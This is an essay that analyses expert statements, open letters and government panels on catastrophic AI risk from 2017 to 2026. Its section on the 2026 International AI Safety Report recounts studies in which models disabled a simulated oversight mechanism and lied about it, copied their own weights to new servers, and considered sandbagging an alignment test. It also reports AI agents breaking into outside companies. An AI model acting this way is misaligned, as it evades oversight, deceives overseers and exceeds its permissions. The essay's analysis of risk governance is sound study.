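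Blue and Hogan also say that ways to circumvent regulation were one of the main themes of the sessions. The programme gives little support for this. The session on law asked how legal systems and treaties could keep pace with AI, and its speakers included Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch. Only five of the 23 principles are about the long term, while others cover privacy, explanations for automated decisions in court, and sharing the wealth that AI creates.

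These corrections weaken the charge that the meeting ignored present harms. The objection about who had a say would stand even with a longer guest list, because the institute chose all 157 guests and nobody outside could propose or reject a principle.

Aguirre told Gizmodo in 2017 that the organisers wanted a very diverse group but also wanted to "ground the process in the expert knowledge" of developers, who understand what the systems can do and where they may be going. Lin argued that engineers share moral responsibility for what people do with their inventions and should therefore help to steer those inventions early. He thought norms without legal force could still change behaviour, and said the United States largely observes the treaty against landmines although it hasn't signed it. He also warned that people would be in for "a rough ride" if principles were their main defence.

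After publishing the list, the Future of Life Institute opened a discussion page for each theme. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* invited disagreement, but the moderators would not accept comments that failed to address a topic "in a scientific and rational manner". The text was already final, so the public could comment on it but not change it.

Aguirre's argument from expertise is good for some principles and poor for others. Developers know more than most people about whether AI might have an upper limit, or whether engineers can find out why a system failed, but they have no special knowledge of how to share prosperity or which ethical ideals superintelligence should serve. Berg made a similar distinction when he doubted that his format would work for disputes about deeply held values. The argument is mixed for catastrophic risk. The question is partly technical, but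 in 2017 nobody had a record of predicting such risks correctly, and the developers had a stake in the answer.

If the organisers had kept the 90% rule but invited a more representative group, including trade unions, religious leaders and officials from many more countries, fewer principles would have passed, and those that did would probably have been even vaguer. To get both a wider group and a more precise text, they would have had to lower the threshold and publish the votes.

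### What later supporters were agreeing to

After the conference, other people could sign the list. Gizmodo counted nearly 2,300 supporters in 2017, including 880 AI and robotics researchers, and the counter on the institute's website has since reached 5,720. The final survey had asked participants about each principle separately, but later signatories could only endorse all 23 together. They could sign without liking every one, as Weld did.

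In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. According to Blue and Hogan, the letter cited the "widely-endorsed" Asilomar principles and quoted the Importance principle. Signing that principle in 2017 did not mean endorsing a pause, though many signatories may well have wanted one.

California's legislature went further and endorsed the whole list. In 2018 state Assembly member Kevin Kiley proposed resolution ACR 215, which had 73 sponsors according to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018). The Assembly passed it in June and the Senate passed it unanimously in August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) called this historic, but acknowledged that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

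In 2023, after ChatGPT had made AI a public issue, the Assembly considered ACR 96, a resolution almost identical to the one in which California had endorsed the principles in 2018. It passed by 74 votes to 0 on 14 August, on the consent calendar, which legislatures use for business they expect nobody to oppose. CalMatters' *ACR 96* (2023) records that the Senate sent it to its judiciary committee nine days later, and that it got no further.

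The briefing for Assembly members shows how much the meaning of the list had drifted. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *ACR 96* (2023) explained that the principles were meant to put people's wellbeing ahead of corporate profits, although none of the 23 mentions profits. The briefing also quoted that year's one-sentence statement on extinction from AI and said the resolution did not specifically address that threat, even though a few pages earlier the briefing had reprinted all 23 principles, including the one on "catastrophic or existential risks". No organisation had registered support for the resolution or opposition to it.

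## Why did experts turn to one-sentence statements, and what do the signatures show?

On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the sentence on extinction that California's committee staff quoted that year. More than 350 people had signed it, and they didn't have to attend a meeting or vote on a draft to do so.

At Asilomar in 2017, the organisers chose the guests first and then adjusted the text until at least 90% of them supported each principle. For a sign-on statement, organisers settle the text first and then collect signatures from people who agree with it. This is much quicker than a conference, and it lets them publish a strong sentence that most experts might reject, because those who reject it don't sign.

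### The pause letter of March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, in March 2023, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about a week later. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories don't stop quickly. The signatories also ask for shared safety rules with outside auditors, new regulators, tracking of large collections of computing power, watermarks on AI output, legal liability for harm, public money for safety research, and institutions to cope with economic and political upheaval.

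According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff wrote the letter after consulting experts such as Bengio and Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. The other signatories "only found out about the letter when asked to sign".

A long letter gives people more to disagree with. Signing this one without reservations meant accepting a pause, its length, GPT-4 as the dividing line, and government action if the companies refused. Some signatories publicly qualified their support, and the institute answered that it didn't think full consensus was possible. It also had to explain what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and suggested measuring this by the amount of computation in a training run.

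Four AI experts objected to the letter's use of their work, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. This could happen because the drafters cited writers who see different serious risks to support a single claim about "profound risks to society and humanity". They cited both Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others.

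Someone shared the letter on social media before the institute was ready to publish it, and false signatures appeared, including those of Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Altman's made it look as if he was telling his own company to stop work. Anthony Aguirre of the institute confirms in Pirate Wires' *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that both were fake.

The institute defended the idea of a pause by pointing to the biologists of 1975, and wrote that "leading scientists and government experts" had prohibited certain experiments. But Berg's committee had not sought official government representatives. Blue and Hogan point out that the biologists paused first, so that they had time to meet and write rules, whereas the institute published its principles in 2017 and asked for a pause six years later.

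The institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. But few of the early ones came from the leading AI companies (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*), which would have had to stop.

### The sentence of May 2023

David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had "initiated" the second statement. He said extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field, and that researchers feared raising it would hurt their careers.

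The Center for AI Safety wrote the 22-word text. Its signatories say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like the prevention of pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to whole societies. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who shared a general concern but might disagree about the exact risks or the remedies. He didn't want to offer a "menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. The March letter was fairly close to such a menu.

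The Center first showed the statement to a few famous researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about AI's dangers. The statement then reached several of the major AI companies, where some employees signed. This order probably helped, since an employee risks less by signing below Hinton than by going first.

The Center for AI Safety confirmed signatories by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Later signatories gave their work email, title and affiliation in an online form, and could tick a box to say they were AI scientists. The form has no question about how they interpret the statement.

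The signatories came from more than two dozen countries, including China, Russia, India and Brazil, and from law, philosophy, economics, medicine and climate science as well as computing. One version of the list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* has 50 names, of which the Center labels 29 AI scientists and 21 "other notable figures". Based on their affiliations, 20 of the 50 worked for companies that develop AI, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

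A longer copy of the list has about 190 names, including an Apollo astronaut, a former prime minister of Nepal and the musician Grimes. Only about eight of them have job titles that mention weapons, disarmament, nuclear science or infectious disease. The statement groups AI with nuclear war and pandemics, so readers might have wanted more signatures from people who study those two risks.

Neither Yann LeCun, who led Meta's AI research, nor any other leader at Meta had signed when the statement came out, though the longer list includes one of the company's research scientists.

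### What the signatories left open

The sentence doesn't include a probability, so a signatory could put the chance of extinction at 50% or at one in a thousand. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance means eight million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, and many people would call that risk a global priority.

The statement also gives no date for the danger, so someone who expects it within five years can sign alongside someone who expects it after a century. It gives no mechanism either, and loss of control, a germ that terrorists design with AI's help, and a war between automated armies could all lead to extinction "from AI".

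The signatories disagreed most about the remedy. In the week before the statement, Altman and two OpenAI colleagues had proposed both cooperation among the leading companies and an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Krueger told the Canadian committee that governments should prevent the development of superintelligence, and that one simple way would be to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Both could sign, even though Altman's company was building the technology Krueger wanted to stop, because "mitigating" covers licences and inspections as well as shutting down the industry.

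People who thought the risk was practically zero still couldn't honestly sign the 2023 sentence. They could accept the Asilomar principle on risks, because it called for effort in proportion to expected impact.

The Center claimed more than its signatories had agreed to. It headed the press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", although the signatories had said only that both should be global priorities. It also said that the coalition was "establishing" extinction risk as one of the world's most important problems, but signatures can show only what people believe, not whether they are right.

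The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable for chief executives, who benefit if people think their products are extraordinarily powerful. It is a poor explanation for Hinton, who had just quit his job at Google, or for the many professors who signed. Critics in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* said the harms that mattered were those AI was already causing, such as amplified discrimination and the use of exploited labour and stolen data.

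The Center for AI Safety replied in its newsletter that the first sentence of its page mentions many "important and urgent risks", and that some remedies serve both groups. For example, if developers were legally liable for what their systems do, that would cover copyright infringement as well as chemical weapons.

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center also noted a change in tone at the White House, where the press secretary had laughed at the idea of extinction a few months earlier. A new federal research plan mentioned existential risk, though officials had presumably written most of it before the statement came out.

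### The prohibition statement of October 2025

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which was almost as short but much more demanding. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports it.

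More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. The press release, which the institute has since republished as Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026), also names five Nobel laureates, Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Prince Harry, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. It names nobody who was running a leading AI company. Three people running such companies had signed the 2023 sentence, but this one would have committed them to stopping what several companies had set as their goal.

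Even with a remedy in the text, supporters disagreed about what they had signed:

- Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.
- Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, described it as an "unequivocal call for a global ban".
- The blogger Zvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, took it to mean that nobody should do anything with a substantial chance of directly bringing superintelligence into being. He thought no reasonable version would do much to slow AI development in the next few years.

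The definition of superintelligence also varies. On the statement's page, it means AI that can significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while in the press release it means AI that outperforms them at "most". Companies could meet the second definition well before the first, so a government that adopted the prohibition would have to decide which definition triggers it.

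The two conditions for lifting the ban are also hard to apply. Somebody would have to decide which scientists count and what share of them makes a "broad" consensus. Asilomar's organisers settled both points with a guest list and a 90% threshold, but the 2025 statement has no equivalent.

The institute released a poll of Americans in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark summarized this as "95% of Americans don’t want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% is everyone who didn't choose the status quo, which may include people with no opinion, so 64% is the better figure.

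### "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026

Employees of AI companies published the next prominent text, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The text has about 150 words and makes its only request in the last sentence, where the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

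The 2026 signatories say the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research. Progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, so society may need the option to buy time. The signatories add that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. Their statement expresses a worry about an intelligence explosion and loss of control, though it uses neither phrase, nor the word "extinction". Unlike the 2023 statement, which warned of extinction but offered no remedy, it proposes preparing one and is vague about the worst outcome.

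The letter had 1,134 signatures by the end of launch day, all from employees of companies that build the most advanced models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and a vice president of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the letter as companies.

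In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi gives three reasons why so many people could sign. Signatories were asking governments to prepare for a slowdown, so they didn't have to want one now. The word "pace" sounded milder than "pause". They also didn't have to accept a particular view of how bad things could get. Comments from signatories support his explanation. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive we must coordinate to slow down", while a colleague wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping".

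Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was "softpedaling". He most strongly criticised the phrase "To realize AI's potential", because it implies that AI is good and needs only a little extra care. He also found "emerging risks" ambiguous. He suspected that readers would think of models that break out of a test environment, while many signatories meant that AI might replace humanity. If he is right, the organisers won signatures by hiding from the public what the signatories feared most. Zvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it as necessary to get many signatures.

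Some journalists missed the distinction between preparing to slow down and slowing down. CNN's headline, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), misstated the request. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly described it as a request for help with tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". When asked about the breach on a podcast, Altman said "We may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

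### What a count of signatures can show

| Text | What signatories ask for | Signatures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Six-month pause on the largest models, plus regulation | 31,810 |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | A global priority | Over 350 at launch |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Prohibition until two conditions hold | Over 800 at launch; 134,015 later |
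| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Tools for a possible slowdown | 1,134 at launch |

These numbers don't show that experts prefer a prohibition to a global priority, because the Future of Life Institute let the public sign its letters, while the Center for AI Safety concentrated on experts and notable figures, and in 2026 only employees of AI companies could sign. The 2025 statement had more than 15,000 signatures by the evening of its launch and over 50,000 by the time the Center's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described it. Growth like that mostly reflects publicity. At one point the statement's page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

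The larger problem is that organisers don't publish a denominator. If the Center asked 400 people in 2023, its 350 signatures were close to unanimous, and if it asked 10,000, they were a small minority. For "Pacing the Frontier" there is at least a rough estimate. Andrew Trask, whose figures Zvi reproduces, divided the signatures on the first evening by the number of staff each company had on LinkedIn:

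| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signatures | Staff (rounded) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The list has more than a thousand names, but only about 4% of staff across the three companies signed. Those who didn't sign did not necessarily disagree, since the staff figures presumably include salespeople and lawyers, and many employees may not have heard of the letter on the day it came out. Zvi thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and that far more than 4% of the best-known researchers had signed. The difference between companies may be more informative. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's, perhaps because they worry more, because their chief executive had signed, or because the organisers knew more people there.

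The signatures also don't show who refused. A name may be missing because the person thinks the claim is false, dislikes the organisers, fears an employer's reaction or never saw the email. LeCun's absence is easy to interpret because his views are well known, but the absence of almost anyone else is hard to interpret.

Signatories also have no chance to improve the text or hear it challenged. A physicist who signs a sentence about AI and extinction may have studied the arguments for years or only briefly. The website for "Pacing the Frontier" helped a little by including signatories' comments, which let readers see how much their views varied.

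Defenders can reply that they never meant to run a survey. The Center wrote that its statement was meant to "create common knowledge" of the growing number of experts and public figures who take the most severe risks seriously. When worried researchers keep quiet because their colleagues seem unconcerned, outsiders conclude that only a few eccentrics are worried. Publishing the names together means that nobody has to speak out first. Hendrycks told Roose that people wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers", and described the statement as a "coming-out" for some industry leaders.

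Employees at Google and OpenAI used the same reasoning in a 2026 letter on military AI. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, they accused the US government of trying to divide the companies and wrote, "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand".

Listing some serious scientists who fear extinction from AI is enough to refute the claim that none do, whatever share of experts they represent. The 2023 list, with Hinton and Bengio at the top, does this. It can't show that most experts share the fear, though organisers and journalists often present it as if it did.

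The signatories' names have continued to matter more than their number. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online announcement of the 2023 one-sentence statement, a signatory later wrote that talks to business leaders and officials almost always included a slide with the full text and selected signatories. In his testimony to the Canadian committee, Krueger called 2023 "a watershed moment" but said the world was "not yet taking the steps that are needed", and he asked for an international slowdown or pause.

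## How do government-appointed panels report on catastrophic risk when their members disagree?

Members of a government-appointed panel have to publish one text together even when they disagree, whereas people who reject a sign-on statement don't sign it, and readers never see their objections. Governments also tend to pick members from many countries and fields, so people who fear extinction from AI serve alongside people who find the idea fanciful. What readers learn about catastrophic risk then depends on who can change or block a sentence.

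The International AI Safety Report described the disagreement among experts in detail but didn't measure it. The UN's scientific panel mostly used wording that both sides could accept. An earlier European Commission expert group reduced catastrophic risk to a footnote.

### Who controls the text of the International AI Safety Report

At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The British government commissioned the assessment, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report), and the UK AI Security Institute hosts its secretariat. Yoshua Bengio has chaired it from the start.

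An interim version of the report came out in May 2024. The encyclopedia entry *International AI Safety Report* credits 96 experts with the first full edition, published on 29 January 2025. Scientists who met in Singapore that spring drew on it for a research agenda. Bengio's team issued a shorter "Key Update" in October 2025 and the second full edition in February 2026.

The people involved have very different amounts of power over the text:

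- Governments and international organisations nominate the Expert Advisory Panel. Bengio (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, counts 29 nations, the UN, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, with one representative each. These nominees comment on a draft but don't write it.
- A team of more than 30 people writes the text, under the chair, two lead writers and the leaders of the chapters.
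- Twenty-four senior advisers comment on the same draft. They include Hinton and Russell, who signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, a prominent critic of such fears.
- Companies and civil society groups also review the draft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all did so for the 2026 edition.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the full text, say they take up comments "where appropriate". The writing team had joint discretion over the content, and the chair, Bengio, has "ultimate responsibility". A government can therefore object to a sentence through its nominee, but neither governments nor companies can stop it from appearing. If the writers disagree, Bengio presumably decides. He is not neutral on the subject, since he signed both the extinction statement and the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

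Many governments back the 2026 edition, but only to a limited extent. The nominating countries include China, India, Saudi Arabia, Kenya, Brazil, Israel and Ukraine, and British and Indian ministers wrote forewords. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, is not on the list, and neither is Russia. The list's 29 countries match the official count, so neither was left off by mistake. According to the disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments, the individual contributors or the chair.

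Panel members don't vote and can't attach a dissenting note. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that contributors "differ on some points" without saying who differs about what. Dissent appears only in the body of the report, as a disagreement between "some experts" and "others" in the published literature.

### What the 2026 edition says about loss of control

Bengio and colleagues reserve "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people could regain it only through extreme effort or loss, or not at all. A chatbot that misbehaves by threatening its user does not meet this definition. They focus on systems that actively undermine human control and set aside "passive" loss of control, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that they no longer direct society.

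They write that expert opinion on the likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, and others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. They cite six works for the first view and four for the second. These citations show that both views have defenders in print but not how many experts hold each, so "some experts" could mean one in twenty or half the field.

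Their explanation of why experts disagree is more useful. Three conditions would have to hold together, and a sceptic can doubt any of them.

An AI system would need to hide its behaviour from overseers, carry out long plans and keep running when people tried to shut it down. Researchers have seen crude versions of these abilities in laboratories. In one study, some models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then gave false accounts of what they had done. A model in the same study copied what the researchers had presented as its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to new servers. But models couldn't reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use, and agents lost track of their progress on long tasks.

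The system would also need a propensity to use these abilities against people's wishes. A malicious person could instruct it to do so, or it could learn the wrong goal in training. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were right, but no better at giving right answers.

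For a catastrophe to happen, people would have to deploy the system where it could do great harm. Bengio and colleagues consider how critical the setting is, what the system can access and what it is permitted to do. An agent with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer service chatbot lacks. Competition pushes companies to grant more access, because restrictions slow them down and cost money.

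This breakdown lets two people who disagree about extinction see whether they disagree about engineering, training, or how careful companies will be.

Both sides can cite the experiments. Sceptics can point out that researchers designed many of them to provoke bad behaviour, and Bengio and colleagues themselves write that the models usually failed in basic ways or got caught. But good behaviour in tests has also become weaker evidence, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In one evaluation, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that the task might be an alignment test and considered failing on purpose so that the company would release it.

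Bengio and colleagues conclude that current systems lack the capabilities to escape control, but that governments may have to prepare well in advance for a danger whose likelihood and timing are unknown. They used evidence published before December 2025, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about seven months later.

### Four possible paths to 2030

The writers also had to describe where AI was heading, another subject on which experts differ. They adopted four scenarios from the OECD and called all of them plausible:

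| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Speed of passenger aircraft, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Useful assistants that reason well in standard ways but can't robustly learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Fifty years of steady growth in computing power on chips |
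| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks, though robots still mostly lag behind | DNA sequencing, 2000–2020 |

The scenarios have very different implications for catastrophic risk. In the first two, AI systems probably couldn't run the long independent operations that an active loss of control requires. In the fourth, AI is at or beyond human level within about four years of publication. Bengio and colleagues call the scenarios "plausible" but give no probabilities. That word could describe a 2% chance or a 40% chance of the fourth scenario, and a government would plan differently for each.

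The same chapter does give numbers for a related question, whether AI progress might speed up so much that six years of advances at the 2018 to 2024 pace would fit into two. In a pilot study, the median AI forecasting expert put the chance at 20%, and the median superforecaster, a generalist with a strong record of predictions, put it at 8%. According to the chapter, forecasters' estimates rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This must refer to the superforecasters, since the experts' median was already 20%.

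A minister learns more about the disagreement from two percentages, 20% and 8%, than from "experts disagree". The chair could have asked the hundred or so contributors to estimate the probability of loss of control by a given date, then published the spread of answers without names. The answers would have depended on who was invited, and many contributors would have protested that any figure was a guess. But readers would have known whether "varies greatly" meant a range from 1% to 10% or from 1% to 90%.

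### How the UN chose its panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), or resolution 79/325, sets the rules for the UN's panel. Member states adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025, according to the UN General Assembly record. Under the resolution, the panel must elect two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, and may set up working groups. The co-chairs update the Assembly up to twice a year and hear governments' views. Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, opened a briefing on the panel on 19 June 2026 (United Nations, 2026).

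The UN had more than 2,600 candidates for 40 seats. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres describes an "independent review" by the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. All three belong to the UN system, and the last is part of the Secretariat, which Guterres runs, so the review was independent of governments but not of the UN.

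Guterres announced his list on 4 February 2026, and the Assembly appointed everyone on it for three years from 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*. This time the Assembly voted, according to Minkara of the UN's information centre in Washington. The United States objected to the panel itself and to "the nontransparent way" it was chosen, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported. The US representative, Lovelace, said the country would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

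The 40 members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two each. Eight members come from Africa. Members serve in a personal capacity, so two Americans can sit on the panel even though their government opposes it. The co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

### What the UN panel says about catastrophic risk

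The United Nations panel published its first output, the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, in July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The members write that the gap between fast-improving AI and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". Their examples are novices misusing AI in biotechnology or cyberattacks, and the lack of reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems. They do not mention human extinction or give a probability.

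The UN panel gives loss of control one entry in a list of nine points about AI agents, while Bengio and colleagues spent eight pages on it. The panel's members write that as systems gain more freedom to act, the risk of losing control of "one or more AI agents" grows significantly, but they don't define loss of control. A company that can't stop a runaway program for an afternoon has lost control of an agent in the ordinary sense, so a member who dismisses talk of extinction could accept the sentence.

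The members are similarly cautious about an intelligence explosion. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75% of their new code, and "some forecasters" expect this feedback loop to speed up progress, which would make it harder to control systems that "might eventually outsmart humans". The members' possible long-term trajectories include self-improving agents and an exponential acceleration of the technology, but they give no date. They mention shortages of energy and data as obstacles, but they do not include a lasting stall, the first of the OECD's four scenarios, among their trajectories.

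The panel's mandate is to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus. Its members do this fairly well for economics, where they print forecasts that differ by a factor of about ten and explain what drives them. But they don't report that any experts doubt the danger of losing control of AI, and they leave it off their list of subjects on which the evidence is too thin for confident conclusions. That list does include biological weapons. The members write that AI is lowering the expertise people need to make dangerous organisms, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

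A general disclaimer hides any dissent within the panel. The text represents "a broad consensus", and "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This protects members who disagree with a sentence, but readers can't tell which sentences are disputed. It also makes the UN's publicity look overconfident. In a press release, Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, described the realities in question as "independently verified, and impossible to set aside", but the members had mainly reviewed other people's studies rather than verified them.

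The panel's mandate also shaped its conclusions, because General Assembly resolution 79/325 limits it to the non-military domain. Its members therefore left out autonomous weapons, as well as chemical and biological misuse involving armed forces. This excluded two of the most discussed routes to catastrophe, a war between automated armies and a state's biological weapons programme, regardless of how worried members were about them.

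The UN panel's findings do not independently confirm the Safety Report's. Bengio leads both, and two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the UN panel. The panel's members repeatedly cite the Safety Report, including for the "evidence dilemma", the problem that by the time policymakers have firm evidence it may be too late to act.

### How the European Commission's experts lost their red lines

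The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI had 52 members and spent about nine months on its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the Commission released on 8 April 2019. In *No red lines*, an account of the drafting, the journalists Klöver and Fanta count 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, or 26, half the group, if lobby associations are included. Only four members were experts in ethics. One of them, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger, represented an association of 850 universities.

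Metzinger told the journalists that the group had asked him and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Industry members then pressed to remove the term. The final version uses neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" and refers instead to "concerns" and "tensions" to be weighed against one another.

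Three weeks before the guidelines were published, Metzinger (2019) noted in slides for a European Parliament event that they no longer contained non-negotiable red lines, but still acknowledged that there can be situations in which "no ethically acceptable trade-offs are available". This could be read as an implicit red line, but it doesn't specify which uses are off limits to companies, and the guidelines were voluntary. EU lawmakers later put some bans into the AI Act of 2024, including one on certain kinds of social scoring.

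Metzinger and others had also written a section warning that, in the long term, AI systems might become intelligent enough to act independently, or might develop consciousness or a morality of their own. Metzinger conceded that this was very unlikely but thought the group shouldn't ignore it. According to Klöver and Fanta, two members, the AI ethics specialist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if these concerns stayed in. In the final version they became a footnote, in which some members regard superintelligence, artificial consciousness and similar ideas as possible long-term risks while "many others consider this unrealistic". Häggström, a Swedish mathematician and longtime writer on AI risk, reports in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) that he and Metzinger worked together on some text late in the process,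 none of which was used.

Metzinger blamed industry for the weakness of the guidelines, which fits what happened to the red lines but not what happened to the long-term section. The two people who threatened to leave over that section were academics, although Floridi had recently agreed to advise Google on ethics. The section was also easy to reject because it combined separate ideas. An AI system doesn't need consciousness or a moral code to escape human control, so a member could reasonably dismiss conscious machines and still worry about uncontrollable ones, but the footnote left no room for that position.

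Most of this account comes from people who were unhappy with the outcome. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, confirmed that industry representatives had played down risks, and she singled out Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the lobby group Digitaleurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment, and Klöver and Fanta quote no reply from the Commission, Dignum or Floridi. In an op-ed excerpted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was "not proud" of but also the best in the world on the subject.

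A year later, two of the group's ethicists said in Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* that the Commission's 2020 policy paper on AI showed it had not listened to its own experts. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh's *Und was ist mit der Ethik* made similar criticism that year. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher, now sits on the UN panel.

### How the climate panel's procedure differs

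People often propose an "IPCC for AI". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN bodies founded in 1988, has 195 member governments. Scientists write long chapters, revise them after several rounds of review, and draft a short summary for policymakers. Government delegates then approve the summary line by line, by consensus, in a meeting that lasts several days. The scientists attend and can refuse any wording that contradicts their chapters.

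Governments can weaken or delete a sentence in the summary but can't make the scientists say something false. In 2014, delegates removed several charts from a summary on cutting emissions because they objected to how the charts grouped countries by income, but the full report kept the charts.

The climate scientists also use a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty. They grade the evidence for a claim as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two into a level of confidence. When they are confident enough, they can add a likelihood, such as "likely", which means a chance of at least 66%. The reports on AI have no similar rules for the words "some experts" or "plausible".

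### One disputed claim under each procedure

Suppose half the members of a panel believe that people will probably lose control of advanced AI systems before 2060, and half reject that claim. The results below are invented, but they follow from how each body has worked.

| Procedure | What opponents can do | Text that would probably result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| International AI Safety Report | Send comments, which the writers may or may not accept | "Some experts consider this likely. Others consider it implausible. They differ mainly about future capabilities." |
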